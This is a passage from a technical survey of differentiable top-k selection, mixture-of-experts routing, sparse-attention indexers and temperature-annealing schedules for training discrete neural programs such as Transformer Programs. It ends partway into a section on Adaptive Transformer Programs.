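### Sampling different sets

One remedy is to add noise to the logits before selecting, so that excluded options sometimes get in. With Gumbel noise, this is the Gumbel top-k trick, which *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) used to sample whole sentences from a language model without repeats. Taking the k highest noisy logits is equivalent to drawing k options one after another without replacement. In terms of the race behind the Gumbel-max trick, the winners are the first k options to arrive. After each arrival, the remaining options compete again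 in proportion to their softmax probabilities p. The probability of a pair is the sum over its two possible orders:

$$P(\{i, j\}) = \frac{p_i\,p_j}{1 - p_i} + \frac{p_j\,p_i}{1 - p_j}$$

In the example, this selects the first and second variables 74% of the time, the first and third 16%, and the second and third 10%. The third variable therefore appears in about a quarter of the draws. With the varied inputs, its weight is too low in both pairs that include it, so the gradient raises its logit.

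The gradient still only compares options within the sampled set. Gong and colleagues add a score-function term, which makes a set more likely if its loss is below average. If S is the sampled set, π(S) its probability, ℓ its loss and b the average loss of the other examples in the batch, each example contributes

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{stopgrad}(\ell - b)\,\log \pi(S) + \ell$$

Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary Gumbel top-k training, while λ = 1 gives an unbiased but noisy gradient.

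Gong and colleagues tested this on a regression problem where they knew the correct selection. Each answer was a weighted sum of three vectors from a pool of 64 to 512, and a linear model had to learn which three to use for each input. They compared five existing methods, including plain top-k, top-k with Gaussian noise and Gumbel top-k. As the pool grew, the accuracy of the top-ranked choice fell sharply. Adding the score-function term improved this accuracy by more than 20% over methods that omit or approximate the term.

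The best λ was between 0 and 1. In a language model that chose three of 128 subnetworks, it lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 2.0 points compared with λ = 0 and by 7.0 compared with λ = 1. The method's convergence proof, however, assumes that the k-th highest score always exceeds the next by some fixed margin, which is unlikely while the ranking is still changing.

### Soft top-k

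Another approach gives every option a weight between 0 and 1 and makes the weights sum to k. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport*, treat the selection as a shipping problem:

1. Each of the n options starts with a mass of 1/n.
2. There are two bins, "selected" with room for k/n and "rejected" with room for the rest.
3. Shipping costs depend on the scores, so the cheapest plan sends the top k options to the first bin and the others to the second. This is hard top-k.
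4. An entropy term of strength ε rewards plans that split an option's mass between the bins, which makes the result smooth.
5. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the best plan by rescaling it repeatedly, first so that every option ships all its mass and then so that every bin is exactly full.

An option's weight is the share of its mass in the "selected" bin. With two bins, the solution has a simple form:

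$$p_i = \sigma(z_i/\tau - t), \qquad \sum_i p_i = k$$

Here σ is the logistic function, τ is ε/2 and t is a threshold shared by all the options. Xie and colleagues select the lowest scores, so the signs are reversed here to select the highest. They prove that the weights differ from the hard ones by at most ε ln(2n) divided by the gap between the k-th score and the next. If those two scores are nearly tied, the weights may stay soft until ε is very small. When order matters, Xie and colleagues give each of the top k places its own bin.

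*LapSum* (2025) replaces the logistic function with the cumulative distribution function of the Laplace distribution, which makes it possible to solve for the threshold directly. *SoftMoE* (2026) uses this result to choose subnetworks in language models, with computation that grows linearly with the number of subnetworks.

Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k*, get exact zeros by extending the projection behind sparsemax. Instead of the probability simplex, they use the set of weight vectors whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and sum to k. The closest point of this set to z/τ has the weights

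$$p_i = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ z_i/\tau - t)\big)$$

This selection is exactly hard once the k-th logit leads the next by at least τ. In the example that gap is 1.4:

| Temperature | Optimal transport | Capped projection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0.72, 0.70, 0.59) | (0.89, 0.79, 0.32) |
| 1.5 | (0.76, 0.73, 0.51) | (1, 0.97, 0.03) |
| 1 | (0.81, 0.76, 0.43) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 0.2 | (0.99, 0.97, 0.03) | (1, 1, 0) |

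Options with a weight of exactly 0 or 1 get no gradient, so training with the capped projection can get stuck on a wrong selection, as it can with sparsemax. Sander and colleagues also offer a version that penalises the weights raised to the power 4/3 instead of their squares. With this version, as with 1.5-entmax, an option's gradient shrinks to zero as its weight does.

Their method sorts the scores, which reduces the problem to the simpler one of fitting a sequence that never increases. In an image classifier with 32 subnetworks, each selecting 28 of 400 image patches, the soft version was more accurate than hard top-k, but training took 15 hours instead of 10. They ran the comparison only once because the dataset was so large.

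The straight-through estimator also extends to top-k. Sander and colleagues tried it with a transport-based top-k on a small digit classifier that kept 10% of its weights. The classifier's test error was 5.9%, about the same as with their own methods. In the running example, the component would output the plain average of the first two variables, and the backward pass could use a softmax over all three.

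The methods give the following average gradients with the varied inputs. The right program requires a lower first logit and higher second and third logits, so the gradient should be positive for the first and negative for the other two. The two soft methods divide their weights by two to get an average.

| Method | Gradient on the three logits | Reads exactly two options | Options it must evaluate |
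|---|---|---|---|
| Hard top-2 | (0.32, −0.32, 0) | Yes | The kept two |
| Gumbel top-2 | (0.28, −0.22, −0.07) | Yes, a random pair | The sampled two |
| Optimal transport, τ = 1 | (0.07, −0.01, −0.06) | No | All |
| Capped projection, τ = 3 | (0.15, −0.04, −0.11) | Only when the gap is at least τ | All |
| Straight-through with softmax, τ = 1 | (0.30, −0.16, −0.14) | Yes | All |

Every method raises the third logit, but Gumbel top-2 does so only on average, since about three draws in four leave out the third variable. The straight-through gradient is strong in this example but can still be biased, for the same reason as with a single option. In large networks, the last column often determines which method is used, because the purpose of selecting a few options is to avoid evaluating them all. A small program can evaluate all its variables with little computation, so it can use any of the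 methods.

### Routing in large language models

The largest body of evidence on top-k comes from mixture-of-experts models. These replace a transformer's MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token, so the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. Each of its expert layers runs one shared expert for every token and selects six of 384 others, which allows about 4.3 trillion different sets.

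Standard training treats the chosen set as fixed during the backward pass. *ProbMoE* (2026) argues that this limits exploration of other sets, which can reinforce concentrated routing and leave some experts underused. In the worst case, routing collapses and nearly every token goes to the same expert.

Load balancing is the usual way to bring neglected experts back into use. One method adds a penalty that grows when popular experts get high router weights. DeepSeek's models mainly add a bias to each expert's score, raising the bias when the expert gets too few tokens and lowering it when the expert gets too many. Both methods even out the workload, whether or not the neglected experts would reduce the loss on a particular token.

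*ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) replaces top-k with a ReLU, which turns negative router scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An expert's weight therefore rises continuously from zero as the expert becomes active, whereas in top-k it jumps. A penalty on the weights controls how many experts are active. After every step, training multiplies the penalty's strength by 1.2 if too many experts are active and divides it by 1.2 if too few are. The number of active experts matches k only on average, so individual tokens can use more or fewer.

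Most experts were active when training began, but routing became sparse within about 100 of the 60,000 steps. With eight experts and an average of one active, the model scored 40.0% across seven language tasks, compared with 39.7% for top-k and 38.2% for a model without experts. But a smoother gradient didn't always help. SparseMixer-v2, which keeps top-k but estimates its gradient more accurately, scored 38.4%, and a fully differentiable method that merges experts scored 37.7%.

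Top-k routing can also make training unstable. While training the V4 models, DeepSeek's researchers traced sudden jumps in the loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. They got past the jumps by temporarily using slightly older parameters to choose experts. This adds about 20% to training time while it is on, but they used it only after a jump.

In reinforcement learning, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can send the same token to different experts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes recording the experts chosen during generation and reusing them in training, and reports that this was crucial for stability.

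### A selector with its own loss

DeepSeek-V3.2 also uses top-k to choose which earlier tokens to attend to. A small network called the indexer scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The language-modelling loss doesn't train the indexer at all. Instead, the indexer learns to predict where full attention would look, in two stages:

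1. The rest of the model stays frozen and attends to every token. For each query, training adds up the attention weights of all heads, normalises them into a target distribution and minimises the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the target and a softmax of the indexer's scores. This stage took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.
2. The model switches to top-k selection and all its parameters train. The indexer continues to match the main attention, but only over the selected tokens. This stage took 15,000 steps and 943.7 billion tokens.

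The first stage gives every token a target, including tokens that top-k would have excluded. In the second stage, an excluded token again gets no gradient of its own, so the indexer depends on having already learned a good ranking. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance compared with the previous model, which attended to every token, and the new model scored four points higher on one independent long-context test.

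Later models follow the same order. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the smaller V4 model used full attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion training tokens, followed by a short warm-up for the indexer and then sparse attention. The smaller model selects 512 compressed entries, each standing for a block of four tokens, and the larger model selects 1,024. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) also begins with full attention and a separate loss for the selector. Its selection always includes a block of nearby tokens.

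According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), matching a distribution with the KL loss alone does not constrain the ranking near the selection boundary, where mistakes change the selected set. The paper adds a second loss, the negative log-probability of drawing the teacher's top 2,048 tokens in order without replacement. Gumbel top-k samples from the same distribution over ordered draws, but the paper uses it to learn from a known ranking instead of exploring new ones.

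The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so its computation grows with the square of the input length, as *IndexCache* (2026) notes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduces this computation by reusing selections across layers and limiting later indexers in its decoder to a pool of candidates chosen by an earlier one. This resembles a program that keeps a few candidate positions and narrows them down. It has the same weakness, since a later indexer can't select an entry that the earlier one left out of the pool.

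### How much carries over to programs

Large models can tolerate many imperfect selections. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a router that assigned tokens to experts by a fixed arithmetic rule, without learning, scored 38.8%, achieving about 40% of the improvement that learned top-k routing made over the model without experts. *DeepSeek-V4* also uses a fixed rule, based on the token's identity, in its first three expert layers. Experts can adapt to whatever tokens they receive, so an arbitrary assignment can become useful. But the task determines what a program's variables mean, so training cannot make the current token a substitute for the previous one.

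The same rate of selection errors would also do much more damage in a program than in a language model. *AttentionIndex* (2026) measures fast selectors by recall, the fraction of the true top k that they recover. A language model that misses 1% of 2,048 tokens loses about 20, many of which probably had little weight. In a program, however, a single wrong selection can make the answer wrong.

Load balancing transfers poorly to programs, because a correct program may read one variable in every layer and never read another. A separate loss for the selector is more promising, but it requires a teacher that already attends to the right positions. In a language model, full attention is that teacher. A soft program could be the teacher only if its largest weights were on the right options, and the example with varied inputs shows that a blend can reduce the loss while still reading the wrong variable.

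The regression test by Gong and colleagues is closer to program learning because it checks the selections themselves. It is easier than program learning in one respect, since it has a single layer of selection and the vectors to choose from are fixed. In a program, the right choice in one layer may look useless until an earlier layer is correct. Program learning is easier in another respect, because a gate usually has three to ten options, while the smallest pool they tested had 64.

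When there are only a few options, a program may not need top-k. Three variables form three pairs, and ten form 45. If each pair has its own logit, the program can choose one pair instead of two separate variables, so Gumbel-Softmax or sparsemax can handle the choice. Every pair can start with the same weight, and training can raise the logit for one pair, such as the second and third variables, without raising the logits for other pairs that include either variable.

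## Setting the temperature schedule

All the relaxations described so far have a temperature, which usually starts high and is lowered during training. It has to stay high enough to keep several options available while the rest of the network learns, then fall early enough for the network to adjust to a single choice. In the pattern-completion program, for example, the second head's key gate must not commit to the token variable before the first head has learned to copy, because that would cut off the first head's gradient. If the temperature stays high to the end, the classifier learns to read blends and then receives one-hot vectors that were rare in training.

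*DiPRL* (2026) describes a case of committing too abruptly, in programs that control an agent and learn by reinforcement. An older method, π-PRL, trains a probability distribution over many possible programs, then replaces it with the most likely program halfway through training. Performance drops immediately and never recovers during the rest of training. *DiPRL* attributes the drop to losing everything the other programs had contributed.

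### Linear, geometric and exponential schedules

Let τ₀ be the starting temperature, τ₁ the final one, and x the fraction of the annealing completed. The two simplest schedules are

$$\tau_{\text{linear}} = \tau_0 + (\tau_1 - \tau_0)\,x, \qquad \tau_{\text{geometric}} = \tau_0 \left(\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_0}\right)^{x}$$

A linear schedule lowers the temperature by the same amount at every step, and a geometric one multiplies it by the same factor. *PolyGLU* (2026), which lets each neuron of a language model choose among four activation functions, uses a linear schedule from 1.0 to 0.1. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) covers the same range with half a cosine wave, which falls slowly at both ends and fastest in the middle.

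These choices matter more when the range is wide. For a schedule from 3.0 to 0.01, the share of training spent at each temperature is:

| Schedule | Above 1 | Between 1 and 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| Cosine | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Geometric | 19% | 40% | 40% |

The softmax weights depend on the gaps between logits divided by τ, and halving τ doubles these scaled gaps whether τ starts at 2 or at 0.02. A geometric schedule spaces the halvings evenly over training. The linear schedule keeps τ above 1 for two thirds of training and then makes the scaled gaps grow tenfold in the last 3%, which leaves the network little time to adjust.

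*Reservoir of Importance* (2026) compared linear and exponential annealing in a method for making language models sparser. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, exponential annealing consistently gave lower perplexity and higher average accuracy. The paper attributes this to the temperature falling quickly at first, which leaves time for small refinements near the end. A program has more selections that depend on each other, so it may need a longer period at high temperature than a sparse language model.

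The third common form is exponential decay with a floor:

$$\tau = \max\left(\tau_{\min},\ \tau_0\, e^{-rt}\right)$$

When the temperature decays exponentially at rate r from τ₀ to a floor τ_min, it reaches the floor after ln(τ₀/τ_min)/r steps and then stays there. A geometric schedule is the special case in which the temperature reaches its final value exactly when training ends. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5 at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which takes about 23,000 steps if the rate applies per step.

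*Elastic Attention* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to train a small router inside a pretrained language model. Based on the input, the router sets each attention head to attend to either all tokens or only some. The rest of the model stays frozen, and training takes 300 steps. With Llama-3.1-8B, the router made about 69% of the heads sparse, and the average score on a set of long-context tasks was 53.35, compared with 53.28 for the original model.

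Reusing a published decay rate requires knowing its unit of time. The paper uses a rate of 0.6 and describes the variable multiplied by this rate as the training step. If that is correct, the temperature would fall by 45% per step and a hundredfold within eight steps. If the variable is instead the fraction of training completed, the temperature never goes below 55% of its starting value.

Both *Beyond Softmax* and *Elastic Attention* use straight-through gradients, so the forward pass makes hard choices from the first training step. The temperature affects only the backward pass, so lowering it close to zero is less necessary. This may also explain why some models hardly react to the temperature. *Brain-Aligned Multi-Stream Video Transformers with Sparse Self-Selection* (2026) tested fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 10 with hard Gumbel-Softmax, and the accuracy of its video classifier varied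 by only about two percentage points. The rest of that network can also adapt to whatever the selection returns, while a Transformer Program has much less freedom to do so.

### The usual schedule for Transformer Programs

Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature geometrically from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 epochs (passes over the training data), with a small reduction at every step. The factor per epoch is

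$$\left(\frac{0.01}{3.0}\right)^{1/250} = e^{-\ln(300)/250} \approx 0.977$$

The temperature therefore drops by about 2.3% per epoch and halves every 30 epochs. It falls below 1 near epoch 48 and below 0.1 near epoch 149, so about 40% of training takes place at temperatures below 0.1.

How hard the selections are at each point depends on the logits as well as the temperature. Take a choice between two options, and call a draw blended if neither option gets at least 99% of the weight. The difference between two Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, so if the logits are equal, the share of blended draws is tanh(½ τ ln 99), or about tanh(2.3τ). The last column gives the share when one logit leads by 5:

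| Epoch | Temperature | Blended draws, equal logits | Blended draws, lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 48 | 1.0 | 98% | 40% |
| 79 | 0.5 | 82% | 6% |
| 149 | 0.1 | 23% | 0.6% |
| 250 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.06% |

With a lead of 5, the noise also picks the wrong option in 0.7% of draws, at any temperature. By epoch 149, these errors are about as common as blends. The last 100 epochs remove most of the remaining blends but reduce the errors only if the logits also move further apart. Those epochs may still help, since they give the classifier about 3,200 training steps on nearly one-hot inputs. But a long cold phase may also be risky, since Lee and colleagues found that accuracy can fall late in annealing.

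Selections with more options need a lower temperature before their Gumbel-Softmax samples concentrate near the edges and corners of the simplex. This happens at epoch 79 for a gate with three options and at epoch 144 for a predicate row with ten. A single schedule therefore tends to harden the gates well before the predicate matrices. This order is undesirable because it is often unclear which variable a gate should select until an earlier predicate is roughly right. A separate, slower schedule for the gates would be reasonable to try.

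### Temperature and learning rate

Lowering the temperature τ also changes how far one training step moves a choice. When options are nearly tied, the gradient on a logit grows like 1/τ, and the softmax divides the updated logit by τ again. A step of plain gradient descent therefore moves the scaled logits by an amount proportional to 1/τ², which grows 90,000-fold as τ falls from 3.0 to 0.01.

Adam removes one of the two factors, because it rescales each step to roughly the learning rate or less. At Friedman and colleagues' learning rate of 0.05, one step can move a scaled logit by up to about 0.017 at τ = 3, 0.5 at τ = 0.1 and 5 at τ = 0.01. Without noise, a single step at the lowest temperature could shift a tied choice almost entirely to one option.

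Gumbel noise makes this less dangerous, because the probability of choosing each option then depends on the unscaled logits, which move by at most about 0.05 per step throughout. But the gradient becomes noisier as τ falls. Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, including noise, so in the running example the second logit moves by roughly 0.016 per step on average at τ = 0.1 and 0.005 at τ = 0.01. Learning in the right direction is therefore about three times slower at the end, and slower still if a wrong option already has a large lead.

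One remedy is to lower the learning rate together with the temperature. Zhang and colleagues lower the temperature geometrically from 10 to 0.1 over 50 epochs, while the learning rate follows a cosine from 0.05 to 10⁻⁶. The ratio of learning rate to temperature starts at 0.005, peaks at about 0.027 near epoch 31 and then falls to 10⁻⁵. This prevents any single step late in training from changing a choice much, but a mistake still present in the last few epochs will probably stay.

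Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, can counteract the falling temperature. In *PolyGLU*, each neuron had a set of fixed routing logits and a second set computed from the input. Because of a bug, weight decay acted on the fixed logits during the first half of training, and they were still almost uniform at the end, although the temperature had fallen to 0.1. The model still made nearly deterministic choices because the input-dependent logits had separated. The gates of a Transformer Program have no input-dependent logits, so it is safer to exempt their logits from weight decay.

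### Annealing too quickly: the Neural Language Interpreter

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* provides the clearest test of annealing speed. Its model, the Neural Language Interpreter, learns its own programming language and how to use it at the same time. An inductor reads a few input-output examples and writes a program as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 512. An interpreter then executes the program one token at a time, using the same network at each step to update the state. A special skip token leaves the state unchanged, so programs can have different lengths.

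The model has to learn what each token means. In one task, it was trained on sequences shifted left by one to five places. It learned to use token 231 for a shift of one and token 476 for a shift of two, and it represented a shift of four as 231, 476, 231. When it searched for programs by gradient descent at test time, it also reached 99% accuracy on shifts of six to ten places, which were not in its training data. Without that search, its accuracy on those shifts was zero.

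Both parts use Gumbel-Softmax, with separate temperatures. The inductor's temperature, which applies to the choice of program tokens, falls from 8.0 to 0.5. The interpreter's, which applies to the result of every execution step, falls from 2.0 to 0.5. An ablation on the shift task varied only how long this took. Every run had 100,000 steps in total and stayed at 0.5 after annealing ended. The accuracies are for shifts of the lengths seen in training, averaged over three random starts:

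| Annealing steps | Steps left at 0.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 95,000 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 1.00 |

The total length of training is the same in every row, so a lack of training can't explain the failures. After annealing over 1,000 steps, 99,000 further steps didn't help. A temperature of 0.5 also isn't low enough to saturate a softmax unless the logits are already far apart. A likely explanation is that the inductor and the interpreter depend on each other. The inductor can't choose useful tokens until the interpreter has learned a meaning for them, which requires the inductor to use them consistently. If the choices sharpen before both parts use the tokens in compatible ways, training settles on a language that doesn't work.

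Annealing over more than 10,000 steps brought no further gain, but this threshold comes from one easy task. Harder tasks used slower schedules. Annealing lasted all 100,000 training steps when the model had to combine operations it had learned separately, and all 200,000 on DeepCoder, a benchmark of short list-processing programs.

The threshold doesn't transfer to other architectures either. In the inductor's 5,000-step runs, which reached only 0.41, the temperature fell by about 0.055% per step. Transformer Programs cool faster, at about 0.07% per step, and still learn several tasks almost perfectly. The 0.055% figure assumes exponential decay, which the inductor paper gives in its list of settings, although it describes the decay as linear in the ablation.

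The accuracies also come from a soft model. Even after the test-time search, the interpreter runs the program with soft tokens at the final temperature, because switching to hard tokens could change the result. The ablation therefore shows how slowly the temperature must fall for the model to learn the task, but not how low it must get before someone can extract a program.

### The Discrete Transformer

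Zhang and colleagues do extract programs. Their model, the Discrete Transformer, resembles a Transformer Program, but its residual stream holds ordinary numbers instead of one-hot vectors. It has three kinds of component:

- An attention head selects one variable as its query and one as its key, encodes both as vectors and scores every position, with a learned bias for distance. It then copies a single number from the position it selects.
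- A small MLP selects two numbers from the stream and computes one new number from them.
- A linear output layer adds up the variables with learned weights.

All the selections use a mix of Gumbel-Softmax and Gumbel-Sparsemax that shifts as the temperature falls. After training, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head always looks a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest number in a window. For each MLP, they search for a short formula that reproduces its outputs. Simplifying the result can give a neat program, such as x_t + x_{t−1} − 2x_t x_{t−1} for the parity of the last two bits, which is 1 exactly when the bits differ.

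Two inputs per MLP was a sensible default. A small model with one input per MLP did much worse at adding modulo 3, and using four made the search for formulas harder and less accurate. The exception was the parity of three bits, where two inputs failed and three worked best.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. An earlier method for recurrent networks, MIPS, managed 21, but it can't handle quantities that vary continuously. The Discrete Transformer also learned five tasks of that kind, such as a moving average and a damped oscillator, with typical errors below 0.01. These are the four failures:

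| Task | Accuracy of the program | Squared error of the program | Training loss of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 | 112 | 112 |
| Binary division by 3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Balanced brackets | 0.98 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Binary addition | 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

The extracted programs are about as inaccurate as the models they came from, so extraction is not the main problem. The temperature schedule may not be either, since both models had only one layer. Dividing by 3 requires carrying a remainder from digit to digit, and checking brackets requires tracking the nesting depth. Zhang and colleagues note that computations that pass a state along the sequence may need more layers as the input gets longer.

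Their measurements during training are more useful for setting a schedule. They recorded the soft loss, the difference between the hard and soft losses, and the share of input selections whose leading option already matched the one at the end of training. The soft loss fell first, and the hard model caught up slightly later, as the selections settled into their final state. The lag was most visible on two of the physics tasks, free-body motion and a spring.

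A low soft loss is therefore a poor reason to stop annealing or speed it up. The network may be using a blend that happens to give the right answers, like the weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the running example. The measure of agreement compares each selection with the final one, so it reaches 100% in every run, even when the final program is wrong. It is also available only after training. During a run, one can instead compare the leading options with those of a few epochs earlier.

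The spring task also shows how annealing interacts with the size of the model. One layer with two heads and no MLPs is enough to solve it exactly, from all three random starts. Zhang and colleagues then trained a much larger model, with four layers and four heads and four MLPs in each. They varied the length of the annealing:

| Annealing epochs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 25 | 3.69 × 10⁻³ |
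| 50 | 2.35 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 3.94 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first doubling of the schedule's length made the error about 1,600 times smaller, and the second made it only six times smaller. Their explanation is that redundant components compete to do the same job, and training needs time to settle on one. For instance, two heads that both copy the previous number can share the work as long as the output layer uses some of each head's output. The longer schedules may also have meant more training in total, so this is weaker evidence for slow annealing than the interpreter's ablation. If a smaller model can solve the task, using it is simpler than annealing a large one slowly.

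### Choosing the start, the end and the length

There is no formula for a good schedule, but these results suggest a procedure:

1. Measure time in training steps. Friedman and colleagues used 250 epochs for the small algorithmic tasks and 30 to 100 for recognising names in news articles. The second schedule looks much shorter, but the news data has far more batches per epoch. Thirty epochs come to as many as 13,000 steps, against about 8,000 for the algorithmic tasks.
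2. Choose a starting temperature at which no option dominates. At τ = 3, the luckiest of ten equally likely options typically gets a little under a fifth of the weight, which is mild enough. A short run at a fixed temperature is a good test. If the loss doesn't move because all the blends are alike, the start is too hot. If some logits get almost no gradient, it is too cold. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* builds such a phase into its schedule: it first trains only the network that scores image regions, at a fixed temperature of 1.0, while the rest of the model still receives every region.
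3. Choose the final temperature according to what happens afterwards. If someone will extract a program, 0.1 is a reasonable first choice, provided the logits end up far apart. A floor of 0.5 can be enough for straight-through training or for a model that stays soft.
4. Start with a geometric schedule and double its length until the hard model stops improving. Each length needs several random starts, because one lucky run can hide a schedule that usually fails. To separate slow cooling from extra training, keep the total number of steps fixed and let the shorter schedules wait at the final temperature.
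5. At regular intervals, record the soft loss, the hard loss, the gradient on each selection's logits and the share of selections whose leading option has changed.

These records help to tell the common problems apart:

| Observation | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Choices stop changing while the soft loss is still high | Annealing is too fast | A longer schedule, or a warm phase before it |
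| Different random starts end with different choices and very different losses | Annealing is too fast, or there are many local optima | A longer schedule first, then more starts |
| The soft loss is low early on, but the hard loss stays high for most of the run | Annealing is too slow, and the network has settled on a blend | A lower starting temperature |
| The hard loss is still far above the soft loss at the end | The final temperature is too high, or the logits are too close | A lower final temperature, and no weight decay on the logits |
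| Doubling the length changes nothing | Annealing was already slow enough | The shorter schedule |

Annealing too slowly mostly wastes computation, while annealing too fast can ruin a run, so it makes sense to err on the slow side.

A slower schedule can't fix every training failure. Friedman and colleagues' models failed to learn string reversal from random weights on inputs of up to 16 tokens, but those runs lasted 100 epochs instead of the usual 250. If the schedule was shortened to match, the temperature fell two and a half times as fast, which could explain some of the failures. But Transformer Programs also lost accuracy on inputs of that length when trained for the full 250 epochs, so local optima probably explain much of the rest.

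## Annealing two things at once

A temperature schedule changes how sharp a relaxation is. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) also changes the relaxation itself during training, from Gumbel-Softmax to Gumbel-Sparsemax, which allows exact zeros. This two-level annealing links the two changes so that they happen together. It is meant to keep all the options available while the network learns what they do, then narrow the choice more decisively than a softmax would.

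### The smooth transition

At every step, the model adds Gumbel noise to the logits, divides by τ, and computes both relaxations from the result. It then averages them:

$$y = (1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{soft}} + \alpha\,y_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau_1 - \tau}{\tau_1 - \tau_2}$$

The mix is entirely Gumbel-Softmax at the higher transition temperature, τ₁, and entirely Gumbel-Sparsemax at the lower one, τ₂. (This α is unrelated to the α of entmax.) Lai-Dang and colleagues do not give values for τ₁ and τ₂.

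Their appendix also gives a rule for temperatures outside this range, which contradicts the formula by setting α to 1 at or above τ₁ and to 0 at or below τ₂. If implemented literally, the rule would make the model use sparsemax until the temperature fell to τ₁, jump to softmax, move gradually back towards sparsemax, and jump to softmax again at τ₂. The main text pairs high temperatures with Gumbel-Softmax and low ones with Gumbel-Sparsemax, so the two limits are almost certainly swapped by mistake. Zhang and colleagues use the same mechanism in the Discrete Transformer, with τ₁ as the initial temperature and τ₂ as the final one, and they describe α as rising from 0 to 1.

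The noise draw from the section on Gumbel-Softmax gave noisy logits of 1.01, 1.57 and −0.13. With a temperature that falls from 10 to 0.1, α is 0.91 when τ reaches 1, and the weights are:

| Value | Gumbel-Softmax | Gumbel-Sparsemax | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |

The mix has no exact zeros until α reaches 1, which in Zhang and colleagues' version happens only at the end. Until then, though, an option that sparsemax excludes still gets a gradient. If the right answer is 1, the gradient on the third logit in this draw is −3.4 with Gumbel-Softmax, zero with Gumbel-Sparsemax and −0.39 with the mix. The mix's gradients on the other two logits are much larger, −18.9 and 19.3, so plain gradient descent mostly moves weight from the 7 to the 3, which is also wrong. Adam can turn the small gradient into a larger update.

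The softmax's gradient signal also stays weak during cooling. Its share of the mix, 1 − α, is roughly τ/τ₁, which cancels the factor of 1/τ in the softmax gradient, while the sparsemax part keeps its full factor of 1/τ.

### Exploration ends early

The formula makes α linear in the temperature, but the temperature itself usually falls geometrically. If x is the fraction of training completed and r is τ₂/τ₁, with the transition temperatures at the two ends of the schedule, then

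$$\alpha = \frac{1 - r^x}{1 - r}$$

When r is small, α reaches one half at about the moment the temperature has halved for the first time. In the Discrete Transformer that is after 15% of training. The last column below gives the chance that a Gumbel-Sparsemax draw is one-hot for the running example's logits of 1.2, 0.9 and −0.5:

| Training completed | Temperature | α | One-hot sparsemax draws |
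|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 15% | 5.0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 25% | 3.2 | 0.69 | 7% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.91 | 51% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.98 | 83% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 1 | 94% |

Lai-Dang and colleagues lower the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 epochs. If their transition covers that whole range, α passes 0.5 at epoch 30 and 0.9 at epoch 100.

The last column makes this look less drastic, since at τ = 5 sparsemax hardly ever puts all its weight on one option, but the gradients make it look more drastic. When K options have nearly equal weights, softmax multiplies each option's gradient by about 1/K and sparsemax doesn't, so the sparsemax gradient is about K times larger. Sparsemax therefore provides most of the learning signal once α passes 1/(K + 1). For a gate with three options, that happens after 6% of the Discrete Transformer's schedule, and for a row with ten options after 2%.

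Lowering τ₁ lengthens the softmax phase. With τ₁ at 1 instead of 10, the transition would start halfway through training and reach its midpoint at 63%. Alternatively, α can be made linear in the logarithm of the temperature, which puts the midpoint exactly halfway through a geometric schedule and needs no extra setting.

### Accuracy and program length

Adaptive Transformer Programs combine the transition with two changes to attention. Uncertainty-aware attention blends a head's usual categorical attention with attention based on real-valued scores. A small network sets the proportions from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the categorical attention and a reference distribution:

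$$A_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\tau}{3}\,\text{uniform} + \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{3}\right)\text{one-hot}$$

The one-hot part is the hard version of the categorical attention itself, so the divergence also depends on the temperature. Once τ is 0.01 and the categorical attention is hard, it nearly matches its reference. The divergence is then close to zero for every input, so the blend can no longer respond to uncertainty. If the blend still includes some score-based attention at that point, a list of if-statements doesn't fully describe the head. The published code excerpts contain only categorical rules.

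Position-aware attention adds position encodings to the numbers that a numerical head sums. A first-layer head that previously counted matches now returns a sum that depends on which positions matched. With eight positions, the sum can have up to 256 different values instead of nine, so the lookup tables that take it as input can be much longer.

Lai-Dang and colleagues tested every combination of the three changes on Most-Freq, the task of listing tokens by frequency:

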